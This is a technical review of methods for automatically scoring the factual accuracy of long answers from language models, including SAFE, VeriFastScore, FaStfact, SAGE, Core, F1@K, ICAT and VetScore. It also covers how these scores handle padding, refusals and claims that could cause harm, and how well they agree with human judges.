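Wei and colleagues built SAFE to score answers to LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Half of the prompts ask about a concept and half about a specific thing. The researchers also told the models to give as many details and examples as possible, so the answers contain far more facts than a typical chatbot reply. When Wan and colleagues gave 80 LongFact prompts to four models, the answers averaged 587 words, compared with 223 for biographies. Wei and colleagues tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that larger models generally made fewer errors.

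LongFact doesn't demonstrate well why an evaluator needs the web. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training models to be more accurate, replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE to save money and tested the change on prompts about specific things. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. Some of this agreement is probably due to length, because a long answer will have more supported claims than a short one whichever source the evaluator uses. But it also makes sense that Wikipedia does well on these prompts, since many of the things they ask about have their own pages. The case for web search is stronger for advice, local matters and recent events, which LongFact mostly doesn't cover.

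### SAFE compared with human annotators

SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements, found that SAFE was right in 76, and described this performance as "superhuman". At about 20 cents per answer, SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the annotators, whom Min and colleagues had paid about $4 per answer.

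The cost depends heavily on the evaluator model. Song and colleagues estimated that SAFE's instructions for rewriting claims and checking their relevance cost $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting any content added to them. At that rate, the instructions alone would cost about 60 cents for an answer with 35 claims, three times SAFE's reported total. Song and colleagues presumably assumed a more expensive model.

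If the 100 rechecked cases are typical, and if SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators at most 79%. Both figures could be lower, since SAFE and the annotators can agree on a wrong verdict.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker rather than a real fact-checker. VentureBeat agreed that supporting the claim would require a comparison with experts and details of the annotators' qualifications, pay and working methods.

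Marcus is right that the study didn't compare SAFE with experts, but the annotators' instructions may matter more than their skill. Their labels came from the FActScore study, so they recorded only whether *Wikipedia* supported each claim. SAFE searched the whole web, and so did the researchers who rechecked the disagreements. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, even an expert who correctly labelled it unsupported would have been counted as wrong in the recheck. This may explain why the annotators look so inaccurate here even though pairs of them had agreed on about 91% of claims. The comparison shows that SAFE was a cheap substitute for those labels, and perhaps better than them for judging truth, but it gives little evidence of how SAFE would compare with a person using the same search engine.

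### VeriFastScore: one pass over the whole answer

Checking claims one at a time is slow. Even VeriScore, which has fewer steps than SAFE, makes one model call for each sentence, then one search and one model call for each claim. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, calculate that an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims takes 60 calls and searches and about 100 seconds.

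VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the answer, unchanged, as a search query and collects the top ten results for each. A small model then reads the whole answer together with all the search snippets (about 186) and lists the claims, marking each as supported or unsupported. The model is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on VeriScore's output.

VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for models' average scores. Agreement on single claims was weaker. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on about 18%, and missed 15%. Most of these tests measure how well it imitates VeriScore, so they count it as wrong when it corrects one of VeriScore's mistakes. For example, one answer said that a rainforest's unpredictable weather can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest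 can lead to sudden rainstorms and rejected it, while VeriFastScore extracted the claim correctly and accepted it. In a manual review of 21 answers, VeriFastScore invented no claims but missed some in 29% of them.

The researchers report that it is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. But their average time per answer fell from 104.4 seconds to 23.0, which would make it 4.5 times as fast. They may have calculated the speed-up for each answer and then averaged those, which would give a different result. It also makes fewer searches, which reduced search costs by 39%.

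Searching for a whole sentence can produce worse evidence than searching for each claim in it. If the query is the full sentence about sodium chloride, the results might mostly explain what road salt is made of without mentioning its temperature limit. VeriFastScore's correlation with VeriScore rose from 0.80 to 0.87 when it used evidence that VeriScore had found by searching for each claim, although that test also included other data.

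Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model because prompting GPT-4o to do everything in one pass worked badly. The prompted model's scores correlated with VeriScore's at only 0.33, and it found no claims in about 29% of answers. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so a developer today should test a plain prompt before training anything.

### FaStfact: skipping searches and reading whole pages

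FaStfact searches the web only for claims that the evaluator model can't label confidently on its own. The model extracts claims from a long stretch of the answer and, in the same step, labels each one "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", "likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure". FaStfact skips the search if the label is one of the first three and the model gave it a high enough probability. For example, if the cut-off is 0.95 and the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.99 for the claim that salt lowers the freezing point of water, FaStfact accepts the claim without searching. If the model gives "non-supported" a probability of 0.70 for the claim that salt melts ice at any temperature, FaStfact searches.

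When FaStfact does search, it downloads the pages instead of relying on the snippets in the search results. The pages averaged 7,054 words, compared with 24 for the snippets. A keyword search then finds the passages most relevant to the claim, and the evaluator model reads those.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 400 answers that people had annotated. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines factual precision with the number of claims. The human annotations gave a score of 0.792.

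| Method | Score | Difference from human score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |

FaStfact's difference of 0.012 is small partly because errors cancelled out, as they did for FActScore. Across the five datasets the answers came from, FaStfact scored the biographies 0.156 too high and the other four groups between 0.025 and 0.114 too low, so its errors averaged about 0.07 in size. The annotators also seem to have worked by correcting FaStfact's list of claims, which would make its claims look closer to the human ones than other methods' claims do. They agreed with 93% of its verdicts when all kinds of unsupported claim were counted as one category, and with 87.5% for biographies.

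### A comparison by a competitor

Wang and colleagues introduced ElementCheck, which verifies simple sentences whole, and in the same study tested these methods on sentences from 380 of the same answers and on two scientific datasets. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o mini except VeriFastScore, which has its own model. The search counts cover only the 380 answers, and the figure for FaStfact is the number of page downloads.

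| Method | Searches per answer | Sentences that got a verdict (%) | Balanced accuracy on those sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 96.4 | 53.5 |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| VeriFastScore | 19.6 | 87.9 | 58.4 |
| FaStfact | 4.7 | 44.1 | 59.1 |
| ElementCheck | 21.3 | 80.9 | 64.8 |

SAFE did only slightly better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is "superhuman". This may be partly because a sentence failed if any of its claims failed, and SAFE extracted 94 claims per answer. Wang and colleagues may also have run SAFE with one search per claim instead of several, since the number of searches equals the number of claims.

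FaStfact was cheap but gave no verdict on more than half of the sentences. Its coverage was lowest on the scientific datasets, at 33% and 18%. With GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o mini, its average coverage rose to 74% and its accuracy to 63%, so its results depend a lot on the model. Even the best accuracy in the table is low for someone deciding which sentences to fix.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more evidence helps. A simplified version of ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 55% with ten snippets per sentence, 54% with twenty, and 51% with passages from whole pages. This is evidence against FaStfact's approach of reading longer passages, at least with a small model that irrelevant text can distract. Checking the parts of a sentence separately and searching again for those that remained unclear raised balanced accuracy to 70% with ten snippets. The evaluator also caught 52% of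 unsupported sentences, up from 16%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the second search from the effect of checking smaller parts.

### SAGE: searching again with a better query

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested repeated searching more directly. SAGE writes its first query from the question alone, which avoids assuming that the answer is correct. It then summarizes the top three results, notes whether they support or contradict the answer and what is still missing, and uses those notes to write the next query. After three rounds, the model reads all the summaries and notes, judges the answer true or false, and explains why.

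The researchers compared the verdicts with the majority view of three people, who had a reference answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and judged them. AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, and HotpotQA's require combining several facts.

| Set-up | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
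| One search, results passed straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One round of SAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds of SAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search accounted for about half of the improvement on AmbigQA and more than half on HotpotQA. A fourth round of searching made the results worse because the extra material was often repetitive or irrelevant. SAGE also did worse with Tavily than with Serper, which returns Google results, reaching only 0.70 on AmbigQA after three rounds.

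Badshah and colleagues tested SAGE only on short answers, each of which it judges as a whole. Each verdict used ten model calls and three searches, cost about $0.0043 and took about 27 seconds. To use SAGE on a long answer, a developer would have to split the answer into claims and run SAGE on each one. Checking 23 claims would cost about 10 cents and take about ten minutes in sequence, or less in parallel. The cost is reasonable, but the kappa of 0.91 may not carry over to claims from long answers, which are often vaguer than a short answer to a trivia question.

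### Where search evidence fails

In the simplest failure, a search snippet mentions the topic but omits the sentence that would confirm or refute the claim. Downloading the page can fix this only if the program then picks the right passage.

A true claim may also have no evidence on the web, such as a claim about which streets a village salts first. SAFE and VeriFastScore give it the same label as a claim that the evidence contradicts. FaStfact's evaluator has separate labels for "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", which are much more useful to someone correcting the answer, but all three lower the score equally. A model that writes about obscure subjects will therefore look less accurate than one that writes only about well-documented ones, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

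When sources conflict, the verdict can depend on which ones the search returns. Rajendhran and colleagues found claims for which Google returned both supporting and contradicting passages, which could flip the label. SAGE's judges sometimes gave too much weight to whichever source they had read first.

Some search results conflict with a claim only because they date from a different time. One of SAGE's test questions was where EMNLP, a conference on language processing, was taking place "this year". The right answer was Suzhou when the researchers ran the experiment in 2025, but the 2026 conference is in Hungary. An evaluator that found last year's page would reject a correct answer. Adding the year to the claim before searching would help, but the rewriting step needs the date of the model's answer to do that.

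Several pages can also repeat the same mistake. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can't discount such pages, because it doesn't assess the credibility of sources. This is a particular concern when evaluating language models, because they now generate much of the text on the web. If a model often generates the claim that road salt works at any temperature, and websites publish it, a search for that claim may return the model's own error, which is then counted as support. A query that repeats the claim's wording makes this more likely, since it favours pages with similar wording. Searching for the fact in question, such as the lowest temperature at which salt works, is more likely to turn up other sources.

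An evaluator model may also ignore the evidence and answer from memory. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 13, the evidence was inconclusive, so the judge relied on what it had learned in training and made up a justification. Judges without search tended to accept whatever the answer said. For example, they accepted one model's claim that Erica Campbell sang the theme song for the TV show *Half & Half*, but SAGE found that the singer was Melonie Daniels.

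FaStfact deliberately relies on the evaluator's memory. Its probability cut-off catches claims that the evaluator judges with low confidence, but not those it judges wrongly with high confidence. If the subject model and the evaluator learned the same misconception, FaStfact will accept the error without searching. This is most likely when the two are the same model or closely related.

In the largest group of SAGE's errors, 32 of the 100, the search found accurate evidence, but the judge misread it or reasoned badly from it.

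### Errors in the test data

Researchers measure how often evaluator models misread evidence by giving them a claim and a document and comparing their verdicts with human labels. Seo and colleagues found that many of those labels are wrong or debatable.

They collected 1,749 claims with documents from 14 datasets and had four language models judge each one. At least one model disagreed with the human label in about 40% of cases. Three LLM judges then reviewed the models' reasoning, and 344 cases remained in which the reasoning looked sound even though the verdict contradicted the label. People examined these by hand:

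| What they found | Cases | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model gave good reasons for disagreeing with the label, it was clearly wrong only about one time in five. The two annotators assigned to each case initially agreed just 52% of the time, so even careful people found these cases hard.

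Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much the evaluator may infer. One claim was that a betting company had apologized, while the document reported that the company had deleted an offensive tweet and said "It was a joke, and no offense was meant". Another claim was about the "Red Devils", while the document only said "United". A reader who doesn't know that both are names for Manchester United might not accept it. About 10% of the ambiguous cases were numerical, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable version of 1000.3.

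Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of nine evaluator models. MiniCheck, a small specialized checker, fell from second place to fifth, overtaken by OpenAI's o1 and two other larger models. Some of this drop may come from the method, because the researchers only reviewed cases where a general language model's verdict differed from the label. The corrections were therefore bound to favour models that give similar verdicts. The researchers excluded the four models used to select the cases from the ranking, but the other language models probably give similar verdicts to those four.

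On the ambiguous cases, o1 had an F1 of 9.4 out of 100, below the 13.5 of the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The same selection probably explains this result. These cases were in the set because a strong model had contradicted the label, so other strong models were likely to contradict it too. Seo and colleagues, who find the result unintuitive, suggest instead that the datasets have different conventions for labelling ambiguous claims.

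Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original datasets. They used a language model to remove claims that were too vague or subjective to verify, which eliminated about 42% of the examples, and then sampled the rest to balance the labels. They also didn't check by hand the cases that all four models got "right". The filtering matters particularly for long answers. In a trial on 100 sentences from a dataset of long-form answers, only 32 passed the filter, though it was deliberately strict. Evaluators that score real answers also have to handle the vague and subjective claims that the filter removes.

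Adding nine worked examples to the prompt helped nearly every model. It raised o1's F1 on the cleaned data from 85.4 to 88.7 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.2 to 73.9. The most common mistake, accounting for 47% of errors, was overlooking a small detail of the claim. For example, an evaluator could approve the claim that salt melts ice at any temperature after reading a page that says only that salt melts ice.

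## Combining verdicts on claims into a score for the answer

Once an evaluator has a verdict on each claim, the simplest score for the answer is its factual precision. But a model can raise its precision without giving the reader more useful information, by refusing hard questions, saying very little, repeating a safe fact or adding trivia.

The road-salt answer has four claims, and an automatic evaluator that accepts the seasoning claim gives it 3/4. Suppose the model adds that salt dissolves in water, that the sea contains it, that table salt is white and that people mine it. All four additions are true and none explains why people salt roads, yet precision rises to 7/8. With FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims, the same padding raises the score even more, from 0.17 to 0.68.

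### Filtering out repetition and trivia

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by saying "Biden is a human" ten times. They propose a filter, also called Core, that an evaluator applies after splitting the answer into claims and before verifying them. It aims to keep only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other.

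To measure how informative a claim is, Core uses a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". A model estimates how probable the claim $c$ is given each of these statements, and the claim's weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

A claim with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight such that no selected claim entails another. Two paraphrases entail each other, so Core can keep only one of them.

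The weights also affect how Core scores guesses. If an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter might produce two claims, one of which would be true. Core selects the combined claim because it is less probable than either part, so the answer scores 0.

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of trivia or repetition.

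| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral 7B, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivia | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivia scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. With Core it scored almost nothing, presumably because few claims survived the filter.

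Core lowered the score of ordinary biographies by only about four points. But when the researchers combined it with SAFE, the score of ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Either those answers contained more repetition and common knowledge, or Core discarded claims that it should have kept. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare Core's choices with human ones, so we can't tell which from their experiment. Earlier work that Kartáč and colleagues cite found that Core often omitted claims from medical answers, which suggests that over-filtering explains at least part of the drop.

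An informative claim can be irrelevant. "People mine salt" is neither a repetition nor true of everything, so Core might keep it unless the evaluator turns on an optional relevance check. Core doesn't address omissions.

### F1@K

Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, proposed a score that also rewards an answer for containing more supported claims. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims, $N$ the number of claims checked, and $K$ the number of supported claims that counts as enough:

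$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is 0 if $S$ is 0. The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low, so an answer can't score well by maximizing only one of them.

The table compares two answers at two values of $K$.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 40 | 60 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 30 |
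| Precision | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| F1@64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| F1@32 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

At $K = 64$, B scores higher than A despite its lower precision. Half of B's 40 extra claims are unsupported, but adding all 40 still raises the score because the formula simplifies to $2S/(N+K)$ when $S \le K$. One more claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than $S/(N+K)$, which is half the current score. For A, this threshold is 35%, so a model would gain by adding claims that are more likely to be false than true. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise any further, and a new claim helps only if its chance of being supported is greater than the current precision.

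At $K = 32$, A scores higher instead. The order changes at $K = 50$, so a developer's choice of $K$ also determines how many unsupported claims to accept in return for more supported ones.

$K$ usually depends on the models being tested. Song and colleagues set it separately for each type of prompt, to the median number of claims in all the models' answers. This gave 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for ELI5 and 11 for prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Adding several wordy models to the comparison could raise $K$ and lower the other models' scores, even though their answers hadn't changed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the evaluator, describes $K$ as the median number of *supported* claims, which would normally be lower. F1@K scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same prompts.

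Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K penalizes short, direct answers when a question doesn't need a longer one. In their tests, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 out of 100, and a later version averaged 43.5. They attribute the drop to the later version's shorter answers, which averaged 8.6 sentences instead of 16.0.

Although $R_K$ is called recall, it measures only quantity. With $K = 8$, the original road-salt answer scores 0.50. Adding the missing fact that ice makes roads slippery would raise this to 0.62, but so would adding that table salt is white. Adding all four pieces of trivia would raise it to 0.88. An answer could reach $K$ without explaining why people salt roads.

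A single $K$ also can't suit every question. If five facts fully answer a simple question, an answer containing just those five has a recall of only 5/32 at $K = 32$. An answer to a complex question could have a recall of 1 while covering only a small part of the question.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses F1@K, arguing that nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer should contain. That is a fair reason to count claims, but the count doesn't measure completeness. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls $K$ a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, which seems more honest.

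### Lists of what an answer should contain

Factual recall in the proper sense requires a list of needed facts or topics. Newer methods differ mainly in how they get this list.

*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions. For the 649 questions that came from real conversations with chatbots, four language models wrote answers, and every claim that passed a web check became a reference fact. The other 447 came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, and their reference facts came from highly rated human answers. The researchers removed questions like "What are the top-10 restaurants in Tokyo?", which have too many good answers for any list to be complete.

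| Subject model | Helped write the reference facts for chatbot questions | Recall, chatbot questions (%) | Recall, Reddit questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 77.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 68.4 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 123B | no | 67.3 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 24B | no | 61.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 58.0 | 14.4 |

Liu and colleagues warn that recall may be inflated for models that helped write the list, and the Reddit results suggest that they are right. Llama 3.1 405B was ten points ahead of its 70B version on the chatbot questions but slightly behind it on the Reddit questions, where GPT-4o also lost its lead. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but the problem would affect newer ones in the same way.

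The list used to measure recall contains everything in the human answers, including optional examples and background, so a recall of 17% on the Reddit questions doesn't mean that the answers omitted five-sixths of what mattered. ROUGE has the same weakness, although this recall measure can count a paraphrase as a match.

The list can still reveal an unhelpful answer. Asked why English isn't the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no official language. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 34% because it gave no reasons. Reference facts can also go out of date quickly, as happened here when President Trump made English the official language by executive order in March 2025.

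VeriFact, which extracts and checks the claims, also tries to repair incomplete ones. SAFE, for example, extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the condition that people stopped buying gold jewellery. VeriFact uses three language models to look for such gaps and for missing links of cause or time, and a model then rewrites or adds claims. In a set of answers chosen for having many of these problems, completing the claims by hand changed the verdict on about a quarter of the repaired claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply, so incomplete claims had made precision look too high.

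Listing topics is less demanding than listing facts. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *ICAT*, calculate coverage as the share of topics that at least one supported claim addresses. The ICAT score combines it with precision:

$$\text{ICAT}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to coverage. Suppose the topics for the road-salt question are why ice is dangerous, how salt melts it, when salt stops working and what salt damages. The answer covers only how salt melts ice, because its claim about the temperature at which salt stops working is false and earns no credit. Coverage is therefore 1/4, precision is 3/4, and the score with $\beta = 1$ is 0.38. Adding the four pieces of trivia would raise the score only to 0.39, while adding the fact about slippery roads would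 raise it to 0.62. These scores are much closer to what a reader would want than those from F1@K.

ICAT has three versions. In ICAT-M, people supply the topics and label which ones each document covers. A claim then gets the topics of the document that supports it. ICAT-S uses the same topics, but a language model matches them to claims. In ICAT-A, a language model also generates the topics, up to ten per question.

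ICAT-M, the version with the most human input, agreed least with human judgements of coverage. When the evaluator checked claims against a fixed collection of web pages, the correlation was 0.20 for ICAT-M, 0.49 for ICAT-S and 0.50 for ICAT-A. This makes sense, since a document can cover several topics that the claim doesn't mention. Samarinas and colleagues also report results with web search, but these need checking because, in the January 2025 version of the paper, all 28 scores for the subject models are exactly 0.020 higher with web search than with the fixed collection. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such a uniform difference.

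ICAT-A can score answers to a new question without manual preparation, but Samarinas and colleagues warn that it may favour models similar to the one that generated the topics. If both models omit the damage that salt does to bridges, the answer's score does not drop.

Jafari and colleagues build the list by retrieving pages relevant to the question, extracting facts from them and removing duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the subject, and these ratings determine the fact's weight. In the road salt example, if the slipperiness of ice and the effect of salt on freezing each had a weight of 1, and the failure of salt in severe cold had a weight of 0.5, the answer's weighted recall would be 1/2.5, or 0.40, instead of the unweighted 1/3.

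Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The LongFact lists averaged only 7.4 facts, although the prompts ask for as much detail as possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for each fact on the list and had the highest recall and lowest precision. The length of the list therefore affects which kind of answer scores well.

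Wherever the list comes from, the evaluator must decide whether the answer contains each fact on it. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) focuses on this step. One of its example questions asks for influential European film directors. The model's answer refers to Federico Fellini as "Il Maestro", which a search for his name would miss. It also mentions Jean-Luc Godard, but only as an inspiration for someone else, so a search for his name would wrongly give credit.

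LongRecall works in stages:

1. It splits both the reference answer and the model's answer into facts of similar size.
2. For each reference fact, it finds facts in the model's answer with similar wording.
3. A language model decides whether any of these facts, alone or together, entail the reference fact.
4. If none do, the program searches again by meaning and the language model checks the new candidates.

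LongRecall defines recall as the share of reference facts that pass. Matching facts early saves money because the program doesn't search for them again. But the method assumes that someone has already decided what the answer should contain.

Most of these methods therefore bring back some form of reference:

| Method | Source of the list | What it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| FactRBench, Reddit questions | human answers | several human reference answers, split into facts |
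| FactRBench, chatbot questions | answers from four models | reference facts written by models |
| ICAT-M and ICAT-S | people | a list of topics, but no reference answer |
| ICAT-A | a language model | a generated list of topics |
| Jafari and colleagues | retrieved documents | reference facts |
| LongRecall | supplied by the user | a reference answer or reference facts |

### When some claims matter more than others

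Precision gives a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication year the same weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little a crucial error changes the score in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. GPT-4o wrote paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions, then removed or falsified the most important information in each. For open-ended questions, the average FActScore was 83.62% for the original answers, 83.58% with the key information missing and 78.84% with it falsified.

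Their own metrics use a language model to label the vital claims. On questions with a single answer, such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the precision of vital claims fell from 73% to 49% when the key information was false. Precision hardly changed when that information was missing, because a missing claim can't fail verification. Detecting the omission required a separate list of vital facts, and recall of these facts fell from 52% to 27%.

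The researchers also tried flagging any answer with an unsupported vital claim. This caught 90% of the falsified answers to single-answer questions, but it also flagged 45% of the originals. A flag that appears on nearly half of ordinary answers is of limited use, although some of the originals may have contained real errors.

VetScore, which Kartáč and colleagues published in August 2026, weights claims by the harm they could cause. It checks veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite, so it measures faithfulness. A language model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), based on what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. With $w_i$ as the rating, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 otherwise, the score is

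$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{p}(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{p}}, \qquad p = 2.426$$

The exponent makes high ratings count for much more than low ones. Kartáč and colleagues chose it so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half of the total weight. A claim rated 5 has a weight of 49.6, and a claim rated 1 has a weight of 1. Suppose a sentence contains two claims, a dose rated 5 and a study's year rated 1. The sentence scores 0.02 if only the dose lacks support and 0.98 if only the year does. Plain precision would be 0.50 in both cases.

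Dividing by the total weight can hide the difference that the weights are meant to show. A sentence whose only claim is unsupported scores 0 whether that claim is a dose or a year. Kartáč and colleagues therefore also report an absolute score, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims, giving 49.6 for the dose and 1 for the year.

The weights improved only this absolute score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the evaluator, they raised its correlation with scores based on expert annotations from 0.67 to 0.74. The correlation for each segment's normalized score was 0.77 without weights and 0.76 with them. The experts rated each claim separately, and the researchers combined these ratings using the same formula. The test measures how well a model can replace the experts' ratings, but not whether vets would agree with the exponent or the final score.

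The experts also disagreed more about how harmful an error was (Krippendorff's alpha 0.46) than about whether the excerpts supported a claim (0.62). A developer in another field would need new ratings and possibly a different exponent, since the harm an error does depends on what the reader will do with the answer.

VetScore doesn't penalize omissions, as Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an answer loses no points if it gives the right dose of a drug but leaves out that the drug is dangerous for cats with kidney disease. Dejl, Barry and colleagues argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that omissions in sensitive fields can do as much harm as false statements. To cover both, an evaluator would need harm ratings for the facts an answer should include as well as for the claims it makes.

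### Refusals

An answer that makes no claims, such as a refusal, has an undefined precision (0/0), so every scoring method needs a rule for it. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, which can reward a model for refusing hard questions. F1@K gives them 0, which can reward a model for guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose we ask two models to write about 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones. The cautious model has a precision of 0.9 on the famous people and refuses to write about the rest. The bold model also has a precision of 0.9 on the famous people but 0.3 on the obscure ones. If we leave refusals out of the average, the cautious model scores 0.9 and the bold model 0.6, even though they did equally well on the famous people, the only ones both wrote about. A model could raise its score further by refusing anything slightly difficult.

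F1@K has the opposite problem. If the bold model makes 30 claims about an obscure person and nine are supported, its F1@26 is 0.32. The cautious model gets 0 for answering "I don't know." A biography that is 70% unsupported therefore scores higher than a refusal, and training a model on this score could teach it to make things up.

Evaluators could avoid this by subtracting a penalty for each unsupported claim:

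$$\text{score} = S - \lambda U$$

where $U$ is the number of unsupported claims and $\lambda$ is how many supported claims it takes to make up for one of them. A refusal still scores 0, but with $\lambda = 1$ the biography scores 9 − 21 = −12. Answers A and B from the F1@K example both score 30, and A wins if $\lambda$ is any higher. This formula doesn't prevent padding, but it makes the developer state the price of an error directly instead of hiding it in $K$.

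Whether a refusal is good also depends on the question. A model should refuse to write about someone who doesn't exist, but not to explain road salt. A test could include questions that have no supportable answer and report refusals on them separately. Developers can also compare precision on only the questions both models answered, but this doesn't measure how the models handle questions that one of them avoided.

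### What to report with the score

Besides precision, an evaluator should report the refusal rate and the number of claims, as Min and colleagues recommend, and should count supported and unsupported claims separately. With these figures, readers can detect most of the tricks that raise only precision, although a count of supported claims can still include trivia. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* therefore adds a helpfulness rating to catch answers that are correct but irrelevant.

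Researchers who publish an F1@K score should also report the value of $K$ and how they chose it. Reporting the score at two or three values of $K$ helps, because a ranking that changes between $K = 32$ and $K = 64$ reflects a preference about length as much as a difference in accuracy. For recall, they should say who or what wrote the list and whether any of the tested models contributed to it.

Some errors should be reported individually because an average can hide them. If a medical chatbot's answer contains 60 supported claims and one dangerous dose, its precision is 98%, but the developer needs to see the dose first. The developer could list every unsupported claim with a high harm rating and have an expert read them.

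## How far the scores agree with human judges

Researchers usually test a new metric on data of their own choosing, so readers can't compare the published accuracies directly. A few studies have instead run many metrics on the same long answers and compared the scores with the same human judgements.

### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues ran the first such study on long-form answers in 2023. They hired 13 specialists in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, who chose the better of two answers to each of 140 recent Reddit questions and explained every choice in a paragraph. This produced 260 judgements and cost $845. People had written both answers in 65 of the pairs, and a 2022 version of GPT-3 had written one of the answers in the other 75.

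The researchers added comparisons from two earlier studies, for a total of 3,478 judgements of overall quality. One was the 2021 ELI5 experiment. The other tested WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to search the web and write answers from what it found. The researchers then tested 12 metrics, and the table shows how often some of these gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

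| Scorer | Expert pairs (129) | WebGPT against humans (637) | WebGPT against WebGPT (1,923) | 2021 system against humans (419) | 2021 system against itself (370) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |
| RankGen | 60% | 58% | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| Question likelihood | 63% | 58% | 51% | 60% | 61% |
| QAFactEval | – | 50% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-3, trained on WebGPT preferences | 69% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 51% |
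| Agreement between people | 80% | 73% | 73% | – | – |

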